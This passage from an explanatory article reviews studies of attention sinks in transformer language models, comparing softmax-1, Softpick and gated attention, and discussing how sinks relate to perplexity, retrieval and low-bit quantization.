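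Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained two GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether they used softmax or softmax-1. With softmax-1, the first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, almost exactly the change that gated attention produced, and averaged heatmaps of the two pairs of models could look much the same. But perplexity fell only from 22.9 to 22.7, or 0.9%, compared with 4.4% for the elementwise gate. The models differ greatly in size and data, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the size of the benefit clearly can't be inferred from the change in attention alone.

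In the same study, softmax-1 also lowered perplexity in a Llama-style model, from 17.4 to 17.2. The gain was about the same as in the GPT-2 model, although there was much less of a sink to remove. Without softmax-1, the first token was the most-attended one for only 10.5% of query-head combinations in the Llama-style model, compared with 53% in the GPT-2 model. Kaul and colleagues conclude that softmax-1 has no effect on performance.

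The causal mask determines where the sink forms. Removing the mask among the first ten tokens of an ordinary model made the fifth token the sink.

Another paper, *Softpick*, found softmax-1 less effective at removing sinks. It compared several designs after short training runs of 340-million-parameter models. The first token received an average weight above 0.3 in 35% of heads with softmax, 16% with softmax-1, 9% with a sink logit and 2% with gated attention. The two studies used different measures and different amounts of training, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. *Softpick* reports no test scores for these runs, which were too short to produce capable models.

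### Softpick: no sinks and worse predictions

Softpick itself removes sinks completely. It replaces the softmax with

wᵢ = max(exp(sᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |exp(sⱼ) − 1|

With Softpick, a token with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero but still adds to the denominator. No head in either of the paper's two main Softpick models gave the first token an average weight above 0.2. In the smaller model, more than 99% of attention weights were zero, and *Softpick* describes the maps as easier to read.

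The smaller Softpick model, with 340 million parameters, performed about as well as its softmax counterpart. The larger, with 1.8 billion, was clearly worse than its counterpart, with a training loss 0.12 higher and a score of 43.5% against 49.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. If sinks seriously hurt performance, removing all of them should have helped the larger model. The larger softmax model also had strong sinks in only 15% of its heads, compared with 63% in the smaller one, so Softpick's disadvantage grew as the sinks it removed became rarer.

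The paper offers two possible reasons. The first is that some heads stop producing any output. By the end of training, this is true of about 21% of heads in the larger model and 9% in the smaller. The second, which the paper calls underscoring, follows from the formula. Suppose one token has a logit of 2 and all the others have logits of −3. With ten others, Softpick gives the leading token a weight of 0.40 and softmax gives it 0.94. With 100 others, the weights are 0.06 and 0.60. On a heatmap scaled to its largest weight, Softpick's row would look winner-take-all because only one cell is above zero, but with 100 others the head passes on only 6% of that token's value vector.

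In *Underscoring the Problem*, Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026) removed the negative logits from the denominator in a trained Softpick model to study what they contribute. In their example, the highest weight rose from 0.06 to 0.43, which made the heatmap much brighter, but the bright cells were on the wrong tokens and the model could no longer retrieve information. Models trained from scratch with this change did not learn.

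They also trained a version that calculates attention weights with the same formula as Softpick but ignores the negative logits' share of the denominator when computing gradients. At 230 million parameters, this version found a number hidden in texts of about 1,000 tokens every time, while standard Softpick never did. At 130 million parameters, standard Softpick had found it 99.8% of the time. Sood and colleagues trained each model only once and caution that the difference could be due to chance. If the result holds up, two designs with the same attention formula can differ completely in what they retrieve because their gradients are computed differently.

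### Better models often have more sinks

Among ordinary transformers, however, better models can have more attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters and recorded the share of heads with a strong first-token sink. Doubling the training data lowered perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5 and raised the share from 46% to 63%. With a learning rate far too low, perplexity was 11.8 and the share only 19%. Widening each head from 8 to 128 entries lowered perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1 and raised the share from 4% to 46%. There are exceptions, but the researchers regard the share as a fairly good sign of healthy training.

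This is probably not because sinks improve predictions, but because good training teaches heads when to contribute little to the output, and a head without a gate can do that only with a sink. A model with few sinks could therefore have a gate or have learned poorly, and a reader could not tell which from its heatmap.

When Sun and colleagues added gates computed from the current token's vector, the sinks largely disappeared with "minimal impact on perplexity". Gates that did not depend on that vector left strong sinks. Their experiments therefore reproduce the removal of sinks by gated attention, but not a benefit as large as Qiu and colleagues reported.

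Some of the original team have since taken a similar view. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks and other extreme values let a model rescale everything else, and that removing them without a substitute does harm. They tested this on 2-billion-parameter models by capping the values in the vectors that pass between layers. Without a gate, a cap of 1,000 raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.970, and a cap of 100 made training fail. With a gate, the model trained successfully even under a cap of 10, with a loss of 1.960 compared with 1.957 uncapped. The cap affects more than attention sinks, so the experiment does not isolate them, but it suggests that the gate helps by replacing a function of the extreme values. Without any cap, the gate lowered the loss by only 0.007.

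Removing sinks can have a practical benefit even if predictions stay the same. Su and colleagues list trouble with low-precision storage among the harms that researchers attribute to sinks. Sinks usually come with massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in a token's vector. Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is then harder because these entries use up the available range. Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of their ordinary 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model in 4 bits, and perplexity rose from 22.9 to 680. In a version trained with softmax-1 and a new training algorithm, it rose only from 22.8 to 24.0.

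But softmax-1 could not have done this alone, since it left most of the extreme values at later positions untouched. Removing the sinks also seems unnecessary. Sun and colleagues changed where the model normalizes its vectors, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 but only lowered the share of heads with strong sinks from 46% to 42%. Perplexity improved slightly, to 10.0, and the heatmaps would still have had bright first columns.
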